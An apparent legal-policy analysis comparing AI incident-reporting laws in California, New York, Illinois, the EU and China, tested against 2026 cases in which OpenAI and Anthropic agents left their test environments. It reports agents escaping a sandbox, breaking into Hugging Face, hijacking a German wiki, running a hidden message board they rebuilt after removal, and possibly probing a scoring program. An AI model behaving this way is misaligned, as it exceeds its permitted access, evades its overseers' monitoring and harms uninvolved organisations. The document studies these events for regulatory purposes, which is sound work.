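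The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations objected even to California's longer period. They argued that a developer may not know all the facts within 15 days, and asked for at least 60 days to correct violations. All three laws partly address the problem of missing facts, because they require only a short description of the incident and let the developer amend the report later. But they don't settle what a developer should do if it doesn't yet know whether anybody was injured, and so may not know that a reportable incident has occurred.

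Each state also requires a developer to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours of learning that a reportable incident is likely to kill or seriously injure someone very soon. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* treats the Illinois notice as separate from the 72-hour report, so a developer should expect to make both.

The emergency rule applies only to a "critical safety incident", and loss of control counts as one only when it causes an injury. A model could therefore escape control and start working its way into a hospital's ventilators without meeting that definition, as long as it had not yet hurt a patient. Unless the model also deceived its developer in a way that meets the fourth definition, the 24-hour duty appears not to apply at that stage, even though a warning could still prevent an injury.

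This may be an accident of drafting. The Assembly committee proposed the emergency rule in July, when any theft of weights and any costly loss of control qualified as an incident. Legislators then narrowed the list of incidents, which also narrowed the rule. Any sensible developer would call the hospital anyway, and other laws may require it to, but SB 53 doesn't clearly require that.

All three states exempt these reports from disclosure under public-records laws and will publish only anonymized, aggregated information, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. A state could publish a count of zero for a year in which several dangerous incidents happened but injured nobody.

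### Serious incidents under the EU AI Act

The EU requires less harm than California's catastrophe threshold and counts more kinds of it. Article 3(49) of the AI Act defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four results:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
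- a breach of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The definition sets no minimum for victims or financial losses. A single death is enough, and so is "serious" harm to property, though the article doesn't define "serious". Wiping the bank's records would probably qualify even if the loss were far below a billion dollars.

The EU definition includes the word "indirectly" and, unlike SB 53's cyber provision, doesn't require the model to act unsupervised. It could therefore cover an attack in which a criminal uses a model to write an exploit and then attacks a hospital himself. The provider would still need to find out that the criminal used its model, and the victim may not know.

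The condition for infrastructure is much stricter because the disruption must be both serious and irreversible. An attack that blacks out a city for a day is serious, but it doesn't meet this condition because the power comes back. It might still be reportable because of its effects on people's health or property, but with a longer deadline.

Article 55 requires the provider of a model with systemic risk to "keep track of, document and report, without undue delay" relevant information about serious incidents. It sets no number of days. The deadlines come from the voluntary Code of Practice, and the law firm act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists them:

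- 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights
- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or an infringement of fundamental rights

A reasonable suspicion that the model was a cause is enough to trigger the duty to report deaths or disruption of infrastructure. Under the Code, the reporting periods start when the provider becomes aware of its model's involvement, so a hospital might know about an attack for months before any period begins.

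The five-day category covers cybersecurity breaches, which are not among the four results that define a serious incident in Article 3(49) of the Act. On a strict reading, the Code only sets the deadline for breaches that already qualify as serious incidents. Stolen weights would then count only if the theft led to one of the four results, though a provider's loss of its most valuable asset is arguably serious harm to property. On a broader reading, companies that sign the Code have agreed to report any serious breach, whatever it leads to. Signatories would then have roughly the reporting duty that California removed in September 2025. The strict reading fits the Act better, although the Code's explicit mention of stolen weights favors the broader one.

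Neither reading clearly covers a model that misbehaves without breaching anyone's security or causing measurable harm. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that such an event has no obvious reporting deadline. A near miss that never leads to a serious incident triggers no report, because the Code requires near-miss data only in serious incident reports, where the provider must describe any connected patterns it found after release.

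The EU duties may also not cover models that are only used internally. According to TNW, Article 55's duties apply once a provider places a model on the market, so a company could argue that they don't cover a research model it never placed there. The Code's duties apply throughout a model's lifecycle, according to act legal, which is compatible with TNW's account for a model that eventually reaches the market. The American state laws are broader for models that never do, because they cover any frontier model and their reporting forms include a question about whether the incident involved internal use.

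The European Commission published a template for these reports in November 2025. The initial report covers:

- when the incident happened
- the harm and the victims
- the chain of events
- the model involved and the evidence of its involvement
- the company's response
- what it recommends that the authorities do

A provider that doesn't yet know one of these things notes in the report that the information is missing instead of delaying the report. A root-cause analysis, including the model's relevant outputs and any safeguards that failed, can come later. The provider sends an update every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

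This staged approach handles the Californian objection about missing facts better than a single deadline does. The Commission states that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which should make companies less reluctant to report early, but act legal doubts whether this will hold in practice. Wei and Heim find that reporting systems meant both to teach and to punish are rare, because people report less when a report might lead to a fine.

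### Graded losses in China

China's rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require providers to report illegal content to the government, as Wei and Heim note. The National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures, in force since 1 November 2025, are more relevant to cyber incidents. They apply to anyone who builds or operates networks in China or provides services through them, whether or not AI is involved.

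The measures sort incidents into four grades, and an operator must report anything in the top three. An attached guide gives several alternative criteria for each grade. These are the figures for direct economic loss and leaked personal data:

| Grade | Direct economic loss | People whose data leaked |
|---|---|---|
| Relatively major | At least 5 million yuan (about $700,000) | At least 1 million |
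| Major | At least 20 million yuan (about $3 million) | At least 10 million |
| Particularly major | At least 100 million yuan (about $14 million) | At least 100 million |

SB 53's property threshold is roughly 1,400 times the lowest of these sums and 70 times the highest. Other criteria don't depend on money. They include how long an attack disables critical infrastructure and whether the theft of important data seriously threatens national security. A spy who copies secret files without damaging them could therefore cause a reportable incident.

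Operators of critical infrastructure must report within one hour, central government bodies within two hours, and most other operators within four. An operator that doesn't yet know the cause or full impact reports the basic facts first and adds the rest later. Operators must also file a review within 30 days after they finish dealing with the incident.

An hour is very little time to estimate an economic loss, though an operator can much more easily tell how long its systems have been down. National authorities learn of an attack sooner under these measures than under any of the AI laws, but the first reports are likely to be rough.

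The duty also falls on the operator of the damaged network. If a model attacks a Chinese bank, the bank reports, and the model's developer reports under these measures only if its own network or service suffers an incident. The bank can better measure its losses, but the developer is more likely to know what the model did and whether it could do the same elsewhere.

### Incidents "capable of causing" harm

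The EU's ordinary cybersecurity law shows how a reporting duty can apply before the damage is done. The NIS2 Directive of 2022 covers mostly medium and large organisations in fields such as energy, transport, banking, health care and cloud computing. Under Article 23, they must report a "significant" incident, which is one that:

- has caused or is "capable of causing" severe disruption of the organisation's services or financial loss to it, or
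- has affected or is capable of affecting other people by causing considerable damage

Suppose intruders reach the computers that control a power company's substations, and engineers disconnect them ten minutes later. The lights stay on and the company loses almost nothing. The company would have nothing to report under a rule that requires harm. But the incident is significant under NIS2, because somebody with that access could have cut off a city's electricity.

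Under this wording, the company looks at which systems the intruders reached, what they could do there and which weaknesses they used, and it doesn't have to count its losses or wait for them to occur. It can usually find out much of this within hours. NIS2 can therefore require an early warning within 24 hours of the company becoming aware of the incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month of that notification.

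Under NIS2's "capable of causing" wording, an incident can be reportable without severe consequences, but not every attempted attack is reportable. The directive defines an "incident" as an event that compromises data or services, for example by exposing, altering or disabling them. If the power company's filters had stopped the intruders at the first malicious email, the event would be a "near miss" in the directive's narrower sense, and reporting it would be voluntary.

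The drawback of the word "capable" is that companies have to predict what an incident could cause. Almost any intrusion could lead to a disaster if enough other things went wrong, so a cautious company may report too much. Another may decide that its backups would have prevented any real disruption. The Commission reduced this uncertainty for cloud providers and some other digital businesses with a regulation in 2024. For them, an incident is significant if it has caused or could cause a direct loss of more than €500,000 or 5% of annual turnover, whichever is lower. This gives companies a common threshold, but they still have to estimate losses that haven't happened.

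The same regulation covers incidents that have caused or could cause the theft of a company's trade secrets. NIS2 does not automatically apply to AI developers, but some large developers also sell cloud services. The weights of an unreleased model would very probably be a trade secret, so if thieves copied them from such a company's cloud systems, the company would have to send an early warning within 24 hours. California's AI law would not require a report of the same theft until somebody was hurt.

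### Events, harm and deadlines compared

| Law | Event | Harm needed | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, New York and Illinois | Catastrophic risk materializes | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, on the natural reading | California 15 days; New York and Illinois 72 hours |
| Same three states | Unauthorized access to weights, or their modification or theft | One death or bodily injury | Same |
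| Same three states | Loss of control of a model | One death or bodily injury | Same |
| Same three states | Model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring | None, but the deception must demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk | Same |
| Same three states | Any of the above, with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | As above | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority |
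| EU AI Act, with the Code of Practice | Disruption of critical infrastructure | Serious and irreversible disruption | 2 days |
| Same | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights | Unclear whether the breach alone is enough | 5 days |
| Same | Death | One death | 10 days |
| Same | Harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of fundamental rights | Serious harm, or the infringement | 15 days |
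| China, 2025 measures | Cybersecurity incident graded relatively major or above | For example, a loss of 5 million yuan or leaked data on 1 million people | 1 hour for critical infrastructure, 2 for central government bodies, 4 for most others |
| EU, NIS2 Directive | Significant incident | Compromised data or services; severe consequences need only be possible | Warning in 24 hours, notification in 72 hours, final report a month later |

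## How each law applied to the AI intrusions of 2026

In spring and summer 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic got into or took over other organisations' computer systems. An agent is a model that uses software tools to work through a task in many steps. The intrusions caused no known injuries and no known loss close to $1 billion, so they show what the reporting laws require when a model breaks into a real company but does limited damage.

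### The Hugging Face intrusion

On 16 July Hugging Face disclosed that it had contained an intrusion into part of the systems that run its live service. According to HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026), the company said that an autonomous AI agent system had driven the attack from start to finish. The intruder had reached a limited set of internal datasets and some service credentials, which programs use to log in to other programs. Hugging Face had told law enforcement, but it didn't know who was responsible or which model had powered the attack.

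OpenAI said five days later that its own AI agents were responsible. It had been testing the hacking skills of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased model in a sandbox without internet access, and had turned off the classifiers that normally block dangerous cyber activity. The agents reached the internet anyway and broke into Hugging Face to help with the test, apparently without any person telling them to. They carried out tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

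The known damage was modest. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, a German news report, says the intrusion did not affect other customer-facing models, datasets or software packages. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Duties under the reporting laws don't depend on the developer's intent, so an accident can still be reportable.

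### The state laws, element by element

Only California's reporting duty was in force in July, but the New York and Illinois laws use the same definition, so Arnold and Llerena analyse the three laws together. They rule out the three kinds of incident that require actual harm. Loss of control comes closest to applying, since the agents had left the environment OpenAI built to confine them, but they injured nobody, and Hugging Face's costs don't count as harm in that category.

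That leaves deception of the developer, which has three elements: deceptive techniques that subvert controls or monitoring, use of those techniques outside a test for deception, and materially increased catastrophic risk.

Arnold and Llerena think the agents may have met the first element, because they bypassed OpenAI's restrictions and tried to complete its test with stolen information. But they add that the agents may simply have used every available means to solve the task. Public reports in July did not reveal whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing, and "deception" is hard to define for a system whose intentions are disputed.

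The second element is easier. OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measures how well models exploit vulnerabilities in a controlled environment. As far as Arnold and Llerena know, the test was not designed to provoke an attack on a real company, so the exemption for deliberate tests of deception arguably doesn't apply.

They consider the third element the hardest to satisfy. Autonomous hacking skill makes a model potentially more dangerous, but so do most improvements in capability. They think this intrusion, which caused limited financial loss and no injuries, falls far short of the mass casualties or billion-dollar damage in the statute.

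This seems slightly too demanding. The statutory test concerns what the deception demonstrates about future risk, so a small loss in this case isn't decisive. The agents had attacked a real company without meaningful human supervision, which is conduct of the kind described in SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. But that definition also requires enormous damage, and a break-in at one company is limited evidence that the same models could cause it.

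Arnold and Llerena conclude that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report the intrusion. They object that a developer may need to investigate an event in detail to determine whether it is reportable, even though reporting is meant to reveal such details.

It is unconfirmed whether OpenAI sent a report to California's Office of Emergency Services. If the duty to report applied, the 15-day deadline would have fallen no later than 5 August, because OpenAI knew by 21 July that its models were involved. California keeps these reports confidential, so a filing might not become public. A report could also be very short, and OpenAI's voluntary statements almost certainly contain more detail than the law required.

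On 4 September, the three laws' main authors, Scott Wiener of California, Alex Bores of New York and Daniel Didech of Illinois, responded to the intrusion by calling on the industry to jointly negotiate a safety pact with independent verification, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). They described the agents' behaviour as a "warning shot", but said the pact should not replace government action.

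### What the August disclosures changed

Arnold and Llerena wrote before OpenAI explained how the agents had cooperated. *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, Küsters's analysis for the think tank CEP, recounts a talk that two OpenAI employees gave at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August. Agents had turned an internal package manager, which OpenAI uses to distribute code libraries, into a message board where supposedly independent test runs could share working exploits.

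OpenAI's monitoring did not detect the board for about two months, until unusually heavy traffic caused an outage. OpenAI reset the board and closed the vulnerabilities behind it. A model that was still running rebuilt the board within two days, and the renewed sharing eventually led to the intrusion into Hugging Face.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, published its findings on 26 August in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). It found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be understanding how the test's scoring program worked, rather than stealing the answer key.

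These facts make deception harder to establish in one respect. According to Küsters, OpenAI's presentation indicated that concealment was not the main problem. In parts of their recorded reasoning, the agents appear to have recognised that their actions were illegitimate, but OpenAI had no effective way to pick out such signals from millions of runs. An agent that openly breaks a rule when nobody is checking has escaped supervision without obviously deceiving its supervisor.

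A regulator could answer that using a tool meant for code libraries to carry messages is deceptive. The agents also rebuilt the board after OpenAI removed it, which is good evidence that they subverted a control. But the statute separately requires deceptive techniques, and getting around a control repeatedly does not necessarily involve deceiving anyone.

Presenting a stolen answer as the agent's own work would be clearer deception. A test of dangerous skills is arguably a form of monitoring, because the developer uses the result to decide which safeguards a model needs. A false score could therefore subvert monitoring even if the agent didn't try to hide the break-in. METR's finding about motive complicates this argument, though an agent that studies the scoring program may also want a score it hasn't earned.

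The August facts do more to support the third element. Hundreds of agents joined an attack after OpenAI had already tried to close their communication channel, and its monitoring did not stop them. This suggests OpenAI might also have struggled to stop a more destructive attack. The duty to report remains disputed, but the evidence of increased risk is stronger than it was when Arnold and Llerena wrote.

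A separate duty under SB 53 may have applied before the intrusion into Hugging Face. SB 53 makes OpenAI's framework binding, and because OpenAI had rated Sol High for cyber, the framework required safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use. This duty was triggered by the model's capability and didn't depend on the intrusion. It is debatable whether a test, even one with 1,200 agents, counts as large-scale internal use.

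### The same facts under the July 2025 draft

California's draft of 8 July 2025 would have made a report much more likely. It counted any loss of control that damaged "rights in money or property", however small the damage. Hugging Face had to investigate and contain the intrusion, and it lost exclusive control of some of its data and credentials. Arnold and Llerena describe this as a real cost to an uninvolved third party.

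The draft would probably have required a report, although OpenAI could still have disputed whether it had lost control. Arnold and Llerena consider "loss of control" hard to define, and say it arguably doesn't fit cases like this one. A developer might argue that it keeps control as long as it can shut the model down, but that ability is of little use if the developer doesn't know what the model is doing. OpenAI had tried to keep these agents off the internet, but they spent a weekend attacking another company, which is a loss of control on an ordinary reading.

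The draft's deception category would also have been easier to meet, because it did not require materially increased catastrophic risk. A regulator would still have had to show that the agents used deceptive techniques.

That category might also have covered the message board, which, according to Küsters, OpenAI found and reset before the agents reached Hugging Face. If using the package manager this way was deceptive, the board's discovery would have been reportable under the draft even though no outsider had yet suffered a loss.

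However, a report might not have prevented the intrusion. The agents rebuilt their board within two days, so a developer could have met the 15-day deadline after the agents had resumed sharing exploits. New York and Illinois will allow 72 hours, which is still longer than the agents needed. Officials would also have had to understand the report and respond quickly, and SB 53 doesn't give the Office of Emergency Services a team to investigate a developer's test environment.

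### Whether the intrusion was serious enough for the EU

Under the EU AI Act, a company must report an event that counts as a serious incident if the reporting duty covers the model involved. Both conditions are debatable in the Hugging Face case.

The event doesn't fit easily into the Act's definition of a serious incident. DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, notes that many of the definition's terms are undefined or vague. The intrusion hurt nobody. Hugging Face might argue that its platform is critical infrastructure because many developers depend on it, but the company contained the intrusion, and there is no sign of irreversible disruption.

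If the agents reached personal data, the intrusion may have involved a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights. In July, Hugging Face was still checking whether partners' or customers' data had been affected. The intrusion may also have harmed property, though copied files and replaced credentials may not amount to "serious" harm. California's unamended draft would have avoided this argument because even a small loss could count.

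The Code of Practice may provide a clearer basis for a report. OpenAI has signed the Code in full, according to TNW. The agents arguably caused two cybersecurity breaches, one when they escaped OpenAI's test environment and another when they entered Hugging Face's systems. The incident would fall under the Code's five-day category if that category is read broadly, to cover serious breaches whatever they lead to. Whether it would qualify on the strict reading remains uncertain.

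Hannes Bastians and Maarten Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face intrusion was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. Küsters concludes that the intrusion was not reportable, mainly because of how the Act treats models that are not yet on the market.

A spokesperson confirmed on 23 July that OpenAI had notified the European Commission, according to Swissinfo's *Bruselas dice que tiene «buena colaboración» con OpenAI tras su incidente cibernético*. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reports that OpenAI informed officials before it made the incident public. OpenAI may therefore have met even the five-day deadline, depending on when it first learned that its models were involved.

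OpenAI may have sent the notification without being legally required to. A company that is unsure whether the law requires a report has good reason to report an incident it is about to announce anyway, because failing to report could anger the regulator and gain the company little.

If the NIS2 Directive covers Hugging Face, the company would have had its own, simpler duty to report an intrusion capable of causing severe disruption or considerable damage. There is a strong argument that this intrusion qualified, because stolen credentials can let an intruder reach further systems. Hugging Face could have made that judgement without knowing that OpenAI's models were responsible. However, officials would have learned little from its report about the test environment that failed.

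### Unreleased models and the research exemption

Article 2(8) of the AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Küsters concludes that the intrusion likely fell outside the reporting rules, because the evaluation was internal, the affected model was unreleased, and the reporting duty in Article 55 applies to providers of models already on the market. He considers this a structural gap because developers run their most demanding capability tests before release. Aviation has addressed a similar problem by having independent investigators examine accidents in test flights as well as in certified operations.

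Sol's involvement weakens his conclusion. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, an association of smaller technology companies, notes in its commentary *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* that Sol was already available in Europe and that OpenAI had a duty to report serious incidents involving it. The exemption covers testing before release, so it is a poor fit for a model already on sale. Turning off Sol's classifiers shouldn't change this, because they are safeguards around the model and customers had access to the same underlying model.

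According to TNW, OpenAI said that an internal research model was mainly responsible. OpenAI could argue that any serious incident came from a model outside the Act. Public accounts don't establish how much Sol contributed, but the Act's definition includes harm that a system causes indirectly, so even a secondary role might be enough.

The arguments for covering a future intrusion are less certain if it involves only unreleased models. The exemption doesn't extend to testing in real-world conditions, but MLex (2026), a legal news service, reports that it is unclear how this limit applies when a model escapes a test that was supposed to be contained. OpenAI did not plan to test its agents on Hugging Face's live systems. Yet it would be strange for a developer to have duties if it chose to run such a test but none if poor containment led to the same result.

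The Commission told MLex that internal use of a model, including tests like these, might count as placing it on the market, and that it would assess each incident separately. Developers also use unreleased models for their own programming and research, so under this interpretation the Act's duties could begin months before a public launch. Companies would struggle to plan for this if the Commission waited until after an incident to decide whether a use counted.

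Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, told MLex that a case-by-case approach was "not enough for legal certainty". He said the Act would need an update if the exemption covered models that escape their test environments. In his view, the danger begins when the technology is available, whether or not the public has access to it.

Hardwareluxx, citing Euronews, reports that a Commission official has suggested another approach, under which the Act can apply if a model breaks out of a test environment and this affects the EU market. That would protect European victims of an American test. But the developer would not know in advance whether the Act covered its test, because that would depend on where the model went after it escaped.

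Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, told MLex that the Act should not create a "regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent starts operating in the real world. His concern is reasonable as policy, but the exemption's wording gives companies a serious argument. The EU is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over such incidents, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), so the Commission may soon have to decide how to interpret the exemption.

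### The German wiki

Before the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI's agents had taken over DseWiki, a dormant German wiki for software developers. Swissinfo's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* describes research by four outside experts, who counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents on 4,584 pages between 11 May and 2 July. The agents stored results, shared answers with each other and left clues for later agents. Some tried to get around their own restrictions or exploit flaws in the site.

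OpenAI had allowed the agents to read the website but not to post on it, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover*. The agents got around the restriction and deceived the site's security systems. California's definition requires deception of the developer, so deceiving a website isn't enough by itself. Someone might argue that the agents also deceived OpenAI by communicating through an outside site, but the evidence of catastrophic risk is weaker than in the Hugging Face case. OpenAI probably didn't have to report the incident to California.

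It is harder to say whether the event would have been reportable under the July 2025 draft. OpenAI had lost control of what its agents were doing on the site, and the owner might have had to pay to restore thousands of pages. Even a small cost could have made the event reportable. But if the owner had no plans to use the dormant site again, it might be hard to identify any damage to rights in money or property.

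The EU's definition requires *serious* harm to property, and TNW reports that nobody had demonstrated measurable harm. The wiki is a difficult case for any trigger based on damage, because a regulator would want to know that thousands of agents had learned to coordinate through a public website, even though the owner may have lost almost nothing.

Accounts also differ on whether OpenAI filed a report. On 7 September, CNA's *OpenAI has sent EU incident report on hijacked German website, Commission says* said that Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, had confirmed that OpenAI filed a report on the wiki incident. On 18 September, Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* said that OpenAI had not reported it.

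Regnier's wording may explain the difference. In the remarks Swissinfo quoted, he confirmed that the Commission had received "an incident report" from OpenAI but didn't say which incident it covered. OpenAI had already notified the Commission about Hugging Face, so some journalists may have connected the report to the wrong event. It is also possible that Euractiv was mistaken. Regnier refused to give the report's date, which could have helped settle the question.

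If the report did concern the wiki, it may also have been late. OpenAI confirmed the takeover publicly on 5 September, but its leaders had known about it for weeks, according to TNW. If the takeover was a serious incident, a report sent only after the researchers published their findings would be hard to reconcile with the duty to report "without undue delay".

### RubyGems

Independent researchers also revealed that in May OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online registry of software packages. According to Euractiv, the researchers said the agents had tried to exploit a recently discovered security flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm that they had tried to exploit any vulnerabilities.

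A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but that the company had not filed a formal report. Euractiv infers that OpenAI may be interpreting "serious incident" fairly narrowly. That is plausible, but if OpenAI's account is accurate, even a broad interpretation wouldn't require a report, because retrieving public information is not an intrusion.

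If the researchers are right, the RubyGems case could be a near miss. A failed exploit attempt can still reveal dangerous behaviour, but the EU Act, SB 53 and the July draft would all have required more than a failed attempt before a report was due, unless the agents had also deceived OpenAI. A report could have been useful because outsiders and OpenAI disagreed, and OpenAI's records may be the best evidence of what the agents tried to do.

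### Anthropic's three cases

After the Hugging Face disclosure, Anthropic reviewed more than 140,000 of its own evaluation runs and found three in which Claude models had entered other organisations' production systems. Hardwareluxx reports that a configuration error had given the supposedly isolated tests internet access. The models got in through weak passwords or access points that required no login, not newly discovered vulnerabilities.

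These cases are harder to describe as deception than the OpenAI intrusion. Anthropic had left an internet connection open, and the models used it. They may have gone far beyond what Anthropic intended, but that does not mean they deceived it. No one has reported injury or catastrophic damage either, so the known facts don't trigger California's reporting duty.

Under the July 2025 draft, whether the cases were reportable would again have depended on control and damage. Anthropic could argue that it had not lost control, because the cause was its own configuration error and the models were carrying out a hacking task in an environment they should not have been able to leave. But a developer has also lost control, in the ordinary sense, if its model attacks a company the developer did not intend it to attack. If that counted as loss of control, any damage to the three organisations' property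 rights could have made the cases reportable.

EU law might apply differently to the three cases. Anadolu Agency, in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), names the models as Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model. The exemption for research before release is most relevant to the internal model. For the other two, the Commission would need to know whether each model was on the European market when the intrusion happened and how much harm the intrusion caused.

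The Indian Express reports that Anthropic informed the Commission before announcing the incidents, and that officials expected more information to follow. Such a briefing is not necessarily a formal incident report with the content listed in the Commission's template.

### Events against laws

In the table, "fairly clear" means the public facts appear to meet the main conditions, and "disputed" means the answer depends on contested facts or wording.

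| Event | SB 53 as enacted | SB 53, July 2025 draft | EU AI Act and Code | What the case shows about the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Harm-based kinds: not triggered. Deception: disputed | Fairly clear, as a costly loss of control | Disputed; OpenAI notified the Commission | An injury requirement can exclude an actual break-in at another company |
| German wiki | Harm-based kinds: not triggered. Deception: disputed but weak | Disputed | Disputed; accounts of a filing conflict | Agents can reveal a failure of control while causing little measurable harm |
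| RubyGems | Not triggered on the known facts | Disputed; no damage established | Disputed; no formal report by 18 September | Attempted attacks are easy to miss if reporting depends on their success |
| Anthropic's three cases | Not triggered on the known facts | Disputed | Disputed; Anthropic briefed the Commission | A configuration error can lead to an intrusion without any deception by the model |

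## Which triggers act before harm is done

Even a prompt report on the Hugging Face intrusion would have reached officials after the break-in. Supporters of capability triggers want duties to start earlier. Their argument depends on four premises: a model gains a dangerous skill before anybody uses it to do damage, tests can reveal the skill, a duty that starts at that point gives developers and defenders time to act, and they use that time to prevent attacks or limit the damage. An early warning achieves little if, for example, nobody patches anything before the attack.

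### From a dangerous skill to a warning

Claude Mythos Preview shows that a developer can act on a capability finding before wide release. Anthropic measured the model's hacking skill and limited access to it, and maintainers patched some of the flaws the model had found. But no law required Anthropic to take these steps, and other developers might not do the same.

When an attack depends on a skill, a model must have that skill before it can carry out the attack. For example, it can't exploit an unknown flaw (a zero-day) in a hospital's software until it can find one. But many attacks need no new skill. An essay in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology argues that most cybercriminals are surprisingly low-tech and that their main obstacle is making money from a break-in, not getting in. The criminal who extorted 17 organisations in 2025 used familiar techniques, so a threshold for discovering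 zero-days would have given no warning of that campaign.

The Hugging Face case complicates the premise that testing warns of harm before it happens. OpenAI's agents broke into the company while OpenAI was measuring their hacking skill, so the test itself caused harm. OpenAI first classified a model as Critical about seven weeks later.

OpenAI had already rated GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the test, High for cyber, which a supporter of capability triggers could cite in their defense, but OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to run the test. A duty to isolate a test has to apply before anyone knows the result, so it can't depend on a finished assessment. Legislators could instead attach the duty to training compute, the decision to run a hacking test, or a reasonable suspicion that a model is dangerous. OpenAI acted on such a suspicion in August, when it restricted Astra because it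 could not rule out a Critical rating.

An outcome trigger would have applied no earlier than the damage at Hugging Face, and one that required an injury would not have applied at all.

### How much time a warning buys

Restricting one company's model helps only until attackers can get a similar model elsewhere. The best public estimate of that delay for cyber skills comes from the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber* (July 2026). It compares closed models, which people can use only through the developer, with open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Two leading Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed frontier models that were 4 to 7 months older. For open-weight models from January to September 2025, the gap was 6 to 10 months.

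The estimated lag depends on the type of test. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older, and V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. On the 32-step cyber range, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse there than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not at the frontier, so its lag on long attacks was greater than the headline range suggests.

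A cyber range resembles a real attack more closely than a short task does, but AISI has only a few ranges and treats them as weaker evidence about the gap. When a model stalls on a range, AISI can't tell whether it lacked hacking skill or couldn't sustain a long plan. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open-weight models, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

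Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026. If open-weight models trail by 4 to 7 months, one of similar skill would arrive between August and November. This projection is rough, because GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro caught up with models that came before the large jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. AISI cautions that its finding doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat those jumps.

The next test suggested that they had not yet done so. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, British and American government testers found that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, beat GLM-5.2 on offensive cyber tasks but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin. This result is compatible with a lag of 4 to 7 months, because Moonshot had planned to release the weights at the end of July, less than four months after Anthropic's announcement.

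Many defenders get less than the full interval. Anthropic expanded access to Mythos Preview to 200 organisations on 2 June, nearly two months into the interval. On the same projection, the organisations that joined then had roughly two to five months left. A hospital without access had to rely on patches from others.

Rival closed models can shorten the interval further. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete one of AISI's full attack simulations, soon after Mythos Preview. GPT-5.5 was available to the public with safeguards, so an attacker who could get around them didn't need to wait for an open-weight model.

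An open-weight model's refusals offer little protection, because users can train them away. V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's tasks, but the testers got past this by retrying a few times. Attacks may also become cheaper. A long run on the cyber range cost about $85 with either Opus model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. For the price of one Opus run, an attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro, although each would probably get less far.

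The least certain part of the argument is whether defenders would use the time. Microsoft released a patch for the flaw behind WannaCry about two months before the 2017 attack, but many organisations still had not installed it by then. A few months may be enough for a maintainer to fix a flaw but not for every hospital to install the fix. A duty on developers can't solve that problem by itself, though it could require them to give critical organisations early access and help.

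### The case for waiting until harm occurs

An outcome trigger places no legal duty on a developer whose model never causes the defined harm. Under a capability trigger, a developer might have to restrict a model even if every customer used it to repair software. The volunteers who maintain a small but widely used program might then wait weeks for approval to use the model, or never apply, while criminals looked for flaws in the program with other tools. For some models, delaying defenders could cause more harm than the restriction prevents.

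This dual-use objection is serious because a restriction works by denying people a useful skill. Kevin Frazier, a fellow at the University of Texas law school, partly answers it in *Focusing AI Governance on Qualitative Capability Leaps*, published in The Regulatory Review. He would concentrate regulation on "threshold-crossing capabilities", such as finding and exploiting new vulnerabilities without human help, and leave "boring AI" to existing law, so a clinic's scheduling app would face no special rules.

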